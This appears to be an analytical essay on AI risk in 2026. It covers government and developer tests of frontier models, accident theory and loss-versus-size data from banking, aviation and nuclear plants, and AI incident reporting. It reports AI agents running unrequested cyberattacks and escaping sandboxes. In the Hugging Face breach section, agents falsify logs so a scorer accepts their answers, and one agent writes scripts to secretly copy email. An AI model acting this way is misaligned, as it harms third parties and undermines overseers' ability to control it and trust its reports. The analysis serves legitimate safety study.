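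Successful runs also became faster and cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even when a model already succeeds at a task every time, a lower price lets more people make more attempts.

The test does not show that either model could do the same to a real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' protections, and no security staff were watching the network. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He still called the result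 a significant step up and advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Sol failed under the same easy conditions, so the comparison between models is more informative than the success rate. Halving the tendency cannot offset a rise from no successes to 100% within a few releases.

### Conflicting evidence on tendency

In September, AISI published a test of whether Astra would carry out attacks that nobody had requested. AISI gave the model a simulated security exercise and recorded whether it attacked software outside the exercise's scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity.

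Ambiguous instructions explain only part of this. When AISI rewrote them to say that only listed systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside the list. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

OpenAI's own tests of the same two models gave nearly the opposite result. The software security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

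Both results could be right. AISI drew on information from earlier incidents, which probably led it to situations where models are prone to fail, and a model can improve in most situations while getting worse in a few. AISI's main figure also counts completed attacks, so it depends on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often it succeeds. For example, if Sol attempted an attack in half of its runs and succeeded in one attempt out of eight, it would complete an attack in about 6.3% of runs. If Astra made an attempt in a third of its runs and succeeded in seven out of eight, it would complete an attack in about 29.2%. Those completion rates match AISI's figures, even though Astra makes fewer attempts in this example.

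Those attempt and success rates are invented, and AISI's other observations count against such a generous reading. The researchers found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general, such as creating fake identities, at a higher rate than the older models. Some of these activities take skill, so ability may still explain part of the difference. The cause matters little for the public's risk, because the victim of a completed attack suffers the same loss whether a rise in tendency or in ability led to it.

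OpenAI planned to release the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after internal tests in which, according to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico, in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, links the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models. The episode is evidence that a newer model can exceed its authorised scope more often than its developer will accept, and that the developer can discover this before release and hold the model back. In that case, the public's risk from that model does not rise with its capability.

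OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Because GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking, each use carries more risk if its tendency to misbehave is unchanged, unless OpenAI restricts access or strengthens its other safeguards, and OpenAI says it has strengthened them.

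Other measurements show no rise in the tendency. AISI counted how often five models cheated in its cyber tests by taking shortcuts or forbidden actions, with these results reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
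| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models are too small to mean much. Mythos Preview cheated least, although it was far more capable than most of its predecessors. The rates include only cheating that AISI noticed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes it has caught every case that affected its published results, but a model that hides its cheating well would still have a low rate in this table.

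Anthropic's models have also quickly become less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. The company tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate fell more than twelvefold, while Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. If the improvement carried over to real work, ability and damage together could grow twelvefold before the risk per use returned to its old level.

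It is uncertain whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than any earlier Claude model outside its own release did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, since it may attack a simulated target if it can tell that nobody will be hurt. AISI named test awareness as the main limitation of its own Astra result.

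Capable models can also help to reduce the tendency. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI systems for automated safety research had mitigated all ten failures it assigned them. If models speed up safety research along with other work, the tendency might keep falling fast enough to offset the growth in ability. But people had already identified these ten failures. AISI considers it an urgent and unsolved problem to detect kinds of failure that earlier models never showed.

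### The developers' own ratings

Anthropic publishes an overall rating of the risk that misalignment in its models leads to catastrophe. The rating rose during 2026.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
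| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The February rating is for sabotage and comes from the risk report. Most of the others come from system cards, the test reports that Anthropic issues with each model. The rating is higher in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 than in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, but Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty rather than to the upgrade. It had already moved from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that change by incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, which left Anthropic less certain about the models it already had.

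The change is therefore poor evidence that risk rises from one model to the next. Capability still played some part, because only a model that can break into a computer system can cause that kind of incident. The smaller increases earlier in the year are better evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model as higher risk than earlier Sonnet models, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's view that Opus 5 posed more risk than anything before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had said that the risk from Mythos Preview came mainly from increased capabilities.

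These ratings are Anthropic's judgements of its own products, and none is expressed as a number. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the company's reassuring verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, including a "very low" rating for alignment risk. It does not claim that the model was unsafe. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepts the latest "low" rating but calls such assessments ultimately "a function of vibes".

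Anthropic concedes in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a record of gradual change would be a poor guide to the next model.

### Erratic and systematic errors

Capability may also change the way models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of larger models are more often systematic or erratic. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error in two:

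error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, but more of the error is variance if its answers differ between attempts. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for completely inconsistent ones.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors became. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held across long and short attempts at the same question.

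Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, systematic error (bias) fell faster than erratic error (variance), which suggests that the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

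Error-incoherence can rise even as errors of both kinds fall. Suppose a small model has a total error of 40, of which 10 is variance, and a large model has a total error of 10, of which 5 is variance. Error-incoherence has doubled from 25% to 50%, but the variance has halved. The Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall as they grew.

Whether a model's errors are systematic or erratic affects the risk of common-cause failures. A systematic error makes nearly every copy of a model fail on the same task, while an erratic one leaves some copies working, so it is less likely to add up to a serious event. Erratic errors are also easier to correct when the output is an answer, because averaging many attempts cancels out much of the variance. Averaging can't correct an error after an agent has sent a payment or deleted a database.

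Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. AISI's Astra result complicates that conclusion. If a run counts as 1 when the model completes an unrequested attack and 0 when it doesn't, the right outcome is always 0. If the chance of an attack is p, the total error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total error, is therefore 1 − p. Treating Astra's runs as one repeated task gives 71%, so the attacks would count as mostly erratic. Yet each attack was a long series of deliberate steps towards one end. A model can be inconsistent from run to run but still have the coherence within a run that makes an attack work.

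The researchers also acknowledge that their tasks had clear right answers, so training was unlikely to have rewarded the wrong thing. They expect that when developers specify the goal badly, systematic error will dominate as models improve. The behaviour Anthropic described in Mythos Preview, finishing a task by unwanted means, looks more like systematic error than random error.

### Help for people who intend harm

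A model can also cause harm by doing what it is told. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* separates two routes to severe cyber harm, malicious people using the model and the model acting without authorisation. For malicious use, the relevant tendency is how often the model complies with harmful requests, and safeguards against this have improved. In December 2025, AISI reported that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, up from minutes for an earlier generation of models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts the improvement at about 40-fold. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

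The best experimental evidence that a capable model may add little to what a person can do comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The main measure was whether they completed the core series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. The models had scored well on written biology tests, so high test scores do not necessarily show that a model is dangerous.

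The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. If the groups were about the same size, the percentages mean that four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a real difference in either direction. The models also date from mid-2025.

By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but did not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria thought that, without the model, the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above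 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The participants' and graders' estimates suggest that ability has grown since the trial, but they are a poor substitute for a control group and don't show by how much.

### Whether deployment matters more than capability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that concentrating on capability is a mistake. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. A model has power only if people connect it to tools, give it authority and stop checking its work. They expect people to take these steps slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, because businesses and regulators will want evidence of reliability first. A system that misinterprets its goals should then fail in a minor job before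 anyone trusts it with a major one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that making models safer can do only so much to prevent misuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email usually cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They would put most defences further downstream, such as in email filters and the security of the systems under attack. Of the four factors, they think society can keep access and damage low even if ability keeps rising.

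Much of the 2026 evidence fits this view. AISI obtained its most alarming results after switching off safeguards, and its Zero Energy network had no defenders. When agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real targets, the programmer Simon Willison called this "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given them internet access and disabled the classifiers. AISI itself points to barriers between a controlled test and a real attack, including developer monitoring and the difficulty of gaining initial access to a network. In October, Anthropic reviewed a further set of unintended actions and found that they had minimal real-world impact (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

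A capable agent can gain access that nobody meant to give it, so the argument is weak where it assumes that people decide how much access a model gets. Mythos 5 used resources from outside its weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the Astra models exploited the configuration error in Zero Energy. AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. If more capable models gain more access in this way, limiting access becomes both harder and more important as capability grows.

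Slow adoption is also a more realistic expectation for customers than for AI firms, which can use a new model on their own systems without having to persuade a cautious buyer or licensing body. A hospital may take years to trust an agent with patient records. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and in February 2026 was already using it heavily for research, model training and security, in some cases with no human operator. In its August risk report, Anthropic treats catastrophic harm from customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from its own.

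Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted some limits to their argument. In November 2025, they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical systems, and that AI would stop being a normal technology if a sufficiently strong form of general AI arrived soon. The 2026 tests, which came later, make the advice about critical systems harder to follow, because an operator who never connects an agent to a critical system still has to prevent the agent from finding a way in.

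## Whether larger organisations have more accidents

Keeping an agent out of systems it should not reach depends on an organisation's staff, who set permissions, read alerts and decide when to shut something down. As an AI firm grows, it can put more people on this work, but it also takes on more projects, more handovers between teams and more software that few people fully understand. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about which effect is stronger, mostly in discussing nuclear plants, warships and aircraft.

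### Normal accidents and high reliability

The pessimists' case is normal accident theory, which the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow thought that two features make accidents inevitable in some systems, however careful their operators are. *Interactive complexity* means parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. *Tight coupling* means one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that there is no slack to stop a failure from spreading.

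The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 involved both. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The plant could probably have coped with any one of these faults alone.

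Perrow expected such accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He didn't expect them in dams, which are tightly coupled but simple, or in universities, which are complex but have plenty of slack. Systems with both features are harder to run because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both. He also warned that safety devices add complexity, since a backup is one more part that can fail or mislead operators.

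The theory is more about systems than size, but larger organisations tend to be more complex. Ten teams form 45 pairs that might affect each other's work, while 100 teams form 4,950, or 110 times as many. In practice the increase in interactions is smaller, because most pairs of teams have little to do with each other and a firm can deliberately keep teams apart.

Researchers at Berkeley responded to Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous, complex operations with very few accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* included air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power operations. The researchers found that authority could shift with the situation. On a carrier, orders normally come down through the ranks, but while aircraft are landing, anyone on deck who sees a danger can call a halt. The organisations also trained constantly, kept spare people and equipment,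 and rewarded staff for reporting their own mistakes. If the researchers are right, an organisation can switch between central control and improvisation, which Perrow thought impossible.

An aircraft carrier has a crew of thousands, so size alone does not rule out reliability. But the researchers picked organisations that already had good records, and governments paid for the spare capacity. A company under commercial pressure might not keep that capacity.

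In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long list of close calls, even though the lack of any accidental detonation had seemed to favour the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

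Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that people who feared blame hid or played down their mistakes, which kept their organisations from learning. But the officer stopped the aircraft, so an optimist can count Volk Field as a success. A bigger problem is that Perrow's theory doesn't predict whether an inevitable accident will happen once in ten years or once in 10,000, and neither theory predicts how much a firm's risk changes when it doubles in size.

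### Losses and firm size

Studies of other industries offer some numbers. They often describe the relation between losses and size with a power law:

losses = c × size^b

Here c is a constant, and the exponent b shows how steeply losses rise with size. If b is 1, a firm ten times as large has ten times the losses. If b is 0.6, it has about four times the losses, or 60% less for its size. Merging ten equal firms would then cut their combined losses by 60%, provided the merged firm behaved like others of its new size. If b is above 1, the merger would increase their combined losses.

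In *Is The Size Of An Operational Loss Related To Firm Size?* (2000), the consultants Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa compared the size of operational losses with the revenue of the firms that suffered them. Operational losses come from failed processes, staff errors, fraud, broken systems and outside events. The paper's statistics imply a sample of about 1,860 losses. Loss size rose with revenue to the power of 0.15, or 0.23 after the consultants corrected for the wider spread of losses at larger firms, so a firm with twice the revenue had a typical loss only 11% to 17% larger. Before that correction, revenue explained about 5% of the variation in loss size. The consultants suspected that the type of business, the competence of managers and the quality of internal controls explained most of the rest.

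The study didn't count how often each firm had a loss, so it cannot show whether large firms lose more in total. Data breaches provide evidence on both frequency and total losses. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) matched 4,950 companies listed on American stock exchanges to 735 breaches, which occurred at 400 of the companies between 2006 and 2015. Nine of the ten largest companies had at least one breach. The bank HSBC had 17 and Facebook had eight. The frequency of breaches rose in proportion to market value to the power 0.6.

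Larger companies also had larger breaches. The breach size that only one in ten breaches exceeded rose in proportion to market value to the power 0.66, up to a market value of about $10 billion, and then levelled off.

Each exponent is below 1, but they add up to 1.26 when frequency is multiplied by severity. If average breaches grew at the same rate as the largest ones, a company ten times as large would lose about 18 times as many records, as long as it was worth less than $10 billion. Above $10 billion, only the frequency would keep rising, and losses would grow more slowly than the company. Counting incidents alone can therefore make large firms look safer than they are.

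Some of the pattern may come from reporting, since journalists and regulators are more likely to notice a breach at a famous company. Thieves also choose their targets, and a large company has more to steal, so breaches are a better guide to the theft of model weights than to an AI agent's mistakes.

American banks are the clearest exception to the idea that larger organisations have lower losses per unit of size. In *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020) used confidential reports that 38 large banking groups had to give the Federal Reserve. The reports covered 299,673 losses of at least $20,000 each from 2001 to 2016, including many that were never reported in the press. A group with 1% more assets had 1.2% more operational losses.

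| What the researchers measured | Exponent | A firm ten times as large has | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a single operational loss | 0.15 to 0.23 | 1.4 to 1.7 times the loss | Shih and colleagues |
| Frequency of data breaches | 0.6 | 4 times as many | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Size of the largest breaches, up to $10 billion in market value | 0.66 | 4.6 times the size | Wheatley and colleagues |
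| Total operational losses at large banks | 1.2 | 16 times the losses | Curti and colleagues |

The first and last rows can both be true. If the size of each loss rises with an exponent of 0.2 and the number of losses rises in proportion to the bank's size, total losses rise with an exponent of 1.2.

Curti and colleagues traced most of the effect to failures in duties to clients, faulty products and improper business practices. Their leading example is Wells Fargo, whose staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. At the largest groups, past problems were also more likely to persist and very large losses were more frequent. The economists suggest this is because complex groups are harder for managers to oversee and because a bank that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to be careful. Courts and regulators may also impose heavier penalties on banks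 that can afford them, in which case part of the extra loss does not reflect extra misconduct.

The smallest group in the data had $50 billion in assets, so the study compares large banks with very large ones. A small bank might well do worse than either.

### Harm that spreads beyond the firm

All these figures measure what a firm loses or what thieves take from it, but the argument for collective safeguards depends more on harm to others. Banking research distinguishes a bank's *standalone* risk, the risk that it gets into trouble itself, from its *systemic* risk, which is its contribution to trouble across the financial system. For example, a bank's collapse can leave other banks with unpaid loans.

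*Bank size, capital, and systemic risk* (Laeven, Ratnovski and Tong, 2016) compared large banks in many countries during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Systemic risk rose with size and fell with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, even after the study allowed for the effect of both on standalone risk. *Bank size and systemic risk* (Ratnovski, Laeven and Tong, 2014) found that large banks with more complex organisations created more systemic risk but were not individually riskier.

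The same pattern could hold for AI firms, since a fault shared by every copy of a model does more damage as more companies build on it. The analogy with banks is loose, because banks pass on losses through loans and falling asset prices, while an AI fault would spread through shared software. But in both cases, a firm's own accident record is a poor measure of the danger it poses to others.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

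The studies so far compare firms of different sizes, so something other than size may explain the difference. The sale of American nuclear plants comes closer to an experiment. From the late 1990s, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half the country's reactors to companies that competed on the open market. Some buyers built up large fleets, and critics feared they would cut corners on safety.

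Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared safety at the sold reactors, before and after the sales, with safety at the reactors that utilities kept. The sale dates varied mostly because of state electricity laws, which makes it less likely that buyers simply chose the safer plants. In an earlier version of the study, in her dissertation *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), she estimated that a sale reduced unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. None of these estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level, because such events are rare.

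The reactors also ran more. Output rose by about 10%, so a 9% cut in malfunctions per unit of output would have met the break-even condition. The estimated cut was 28%, significant at the 1% level. Hausman also tested whether the number of reactors the parent company owned mattered and generally found no effect.

A later reply, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), weakens this favourable finding. After correcting problems with the data and methods, it found a much smaller effect on malfunctions, and no significant effect when it excluded 2008 and 2009. The more cautious conclusion is that large commercial owners did not make these plants measurably less safe.

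There is also a plausible reason why larger organisations wouldn't have more accidents. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so every day of shutdown costs its owner a lot of profit. Hausman believes this pushed the new owners towards better maintenance, but only because a strict regulator could close an unsafe plant. She adds that owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe and that nobody can measure the risk of one directly. She assumes that plants with fewer small malfunctions are also less likely to have a disaster. Perrow would have doubted that, since at Three Mile Island the danger came from the way small faults combined.

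### Airlines and the break-even condition

Aviation gives more direct evidence about disasters, because a single airliner crash often kills more than 50 people and so counts as a serious event. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has tracked passenger deaths per boarding on commercial flights worldwide since the late 1960s. The table shows his figures alongside the growth in traffic.

| | Around 1970 | Around 2020 | Change |
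|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers a year | 310 million (1970) | 4.5 billion (2019) | 14.5 times as many |
| Deaths per boarding | 1 in 350,000 (1968–77) | 1 in 13.7 million (2018–22) | 39 times lower |
| Deaths a year at those rates | about 890 | about 330 | down 63% |

Airlines had to cut the death rate by a factor of 14.5 to keep expected deaths level, and they cut it by a factor of 39. The bottom row is one year's traffic multiplied by the average death rate over a longer period, so it isn't a count of actual deaths in any year. It also somewhat overstates deaths, because it uses traffic from before the pandemic reduced air travel.

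Traffic grew by about 5.6% a year over this period, while the death rate fell by about 7.4% a year. Total deaths therefore fell slightly each year on average, which added up to a large drop over five decades. Growth in use does not have to bring more deaths, even in an industry that Perrow considered complex and tightly coupled.

The record describes a whole industry, so it does not show that large airlines are safer than small ones. Airlines also learned from one another's crashes, because official investigators published the causes. Experience did not prevent every new fault. Boeing was one of the most experienced manufacturers in the world, but two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the same flight-control software pushed their noses down. This was a common-cause failure, and regulators had to ground the whole fleet until Boeing fixed the software.

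### Why losses per use can fall

The simplest reason is that much safety work costs about the same however many customers a firm has. Suppose a monitoring team costs $50 million a year. That is half a cent per use for a firm whose models are used 10 billion times a year, but 50 cents per use for a firm with 100 million uses, which would probably hire a smaller team.

Large firms also learn faster. A fault that appears once in 100 million uses would turn up about 100 times a year at the larger firm and once at the smaller one, where staff might dismiss it as a fluke. The larger firm also has a stronger incentive to prevent accidents, because a scandal or a forced shutdown would interrupt a bigger business. That incentive stops working for harms greater than the firm could pay for.

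The banks had all these advantages and still did worse as they grew. The difference seems to be that their losses came mainly from how they treated clients and designed products, across many lines of business. A monitoring team can watch one kind of machine more easily than dozens of divisions with their own sales targets. If so, an AI firm that offers one model through one interface should find growth easier to manage than a firm that adds agents, browsers, medical tools and security products all at once.

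### How far AI firms resemble these industries

If an AI firm followed the data-breach pattern, it would have about 3.2 times as many incidents after growing sevenfold. If it followed the pattern for banks, its total losses would rise about tenfold. Neither forecast is very reliable, because the studies compare firms that mostly took decades to reach their size. A company that grows sevenfold in a year may still be using the procedures of a small firm when it has as many customers as a large one. Research on American banks has found that fast-growing banks have higher operational losses for a given amount of assets, and that mergers have a similar effect.

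AI also differs from aviation mainly in how fast its use is growing. At the airlines' rate of improvement, cutting the failure rate sevenfold would take about 25 years. Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold in under a year. If its use grew as fast and its failure rate fell at the airlines' rate, its expected failures would have risen to about 6.5 times their earlier number. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by 50% in roughly a year, and even that would take about five years to offset at the airlines' rate.

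AI firms can sometimes improve much faster than that, as when sandbox escapes fell across three Mythos models. A software fix can also reach every customer within hours, while an airline has to take each aircraft out of service to fix it. But an update can also introduce a fault everywhere at once, and a newer model can be worse than the last in some respects, as ChatGPT's rates of disallowed content showed.

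AI firms also replace their models quickly, which makes experience less valuable. An airliner stays in service for decades, so engineers who fix a flaw in its fifth year make the next 20 years of flights safer. Some lessons carry over to a new AI model, such as how to set permissions or run an investigation, but knowledge of the old model's particular weaknesses may be out of date by the time the firm has gathered it.

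Agents also fit Perrow's description closely. They interact with tools, websites and each other in ways their designers did not plan, and they can take many steps before a person reviews any of them. Unlike reactor operators, AI firms can loosen the coupling. A firm can hold payments and deletions for an hour before they take effect, give each agent separate credentials, or require approval for any irreversible step. Each measure slows the agent down and so makes it less useful. Under high-reliability practice, a person with the authority to stop the work would also stay nearby. Where Anthropic runs internal work with no human operator, automated monitors do that job.

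Leading AI firms can afford safety teams that a start-up cannot, but it is much less clear that the biggest companies spend their money this way. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked outside experts to grade seven developers on their safety practices. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind, whose parent company Alphabet is far larger than Anthropic, received a C−, and Meta a D. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, both much smaller than Meta, received the only two Fs. The experts judged published policies and survey answers, so the grades are weak evidence about accident rates, but they do not suggest that larger companies are consistently more careful.

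Aviation's safety record also rests on decades of detailed crash investigations. AI firms have had few, if any, serious incidents to investigate, so for now they have to learn from near-misses and smaller failures. How much they learn depends on whether their staff notice these and report them honestly.

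## What AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show, and what reporting misses

The AI incident that outsiders have studied most closely happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI took a week to notice. KQED reported that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

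### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability whose hardest tasks may be impossible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research prototype, which led the effort. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and were relying on an offline sandbox to contain the models.

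About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR (2026). METR, a non-profit research group, investigated the breach with Redwood Research at OpenAI's request.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. By then, they could already produce an answer to any task. They spent most of their effort getting the scorer to accept those answers as genuine, including by altering the logs of their own actions. Early accounts had described the breach as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

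The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible, which it announced publicly on July 21. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in earlier weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

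Arnold and Llerena describe the harm as a limited financial loss, with no physical injury. The breach was clearly a control incident, but it was far from a serious event.

### Other cases

Two of the best-known AI incidents of 2025 involved coding agents in ordinary use. The first was a control incident in July, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. He later recovered the data. The second was a case of misuse, which Anthropic reported in November. Hackers had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them, and Anthropic believed the Chinese government sponsored the hackers.

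Most of the cases that firms disclosed in 2026 came from tests. Anthropic and Meta reported breakouts within days of OpenAI's admission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. Cases at Meta and Google involved the same outside testing partner. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions the hacking of the Australian government's online portal for Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme.

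The public learned about OpenAI's incidents in stages. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on July 30 that OpenAI had disclosed access to four more public services during the same incident. In early September, Reuters tied the company to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. Later that month, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under a new disclosure framework.

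Then in November California sued OpenAI. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed fewer cases. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

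The Hugging Face breach, the incidents involving the four other services and the German case all date from July or earlier, although announcements rose steeply between July and November. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the 80 cases as escapes from containment. An escape could be anything from a forbidden web search to a breach like the one at Hugging Face, so the total is a poor measure of how serious the cases were.

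Some of the later cases did no damage. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injection. If so, a safety measure created a new hazard, much as Perrow warned that backup systems can.

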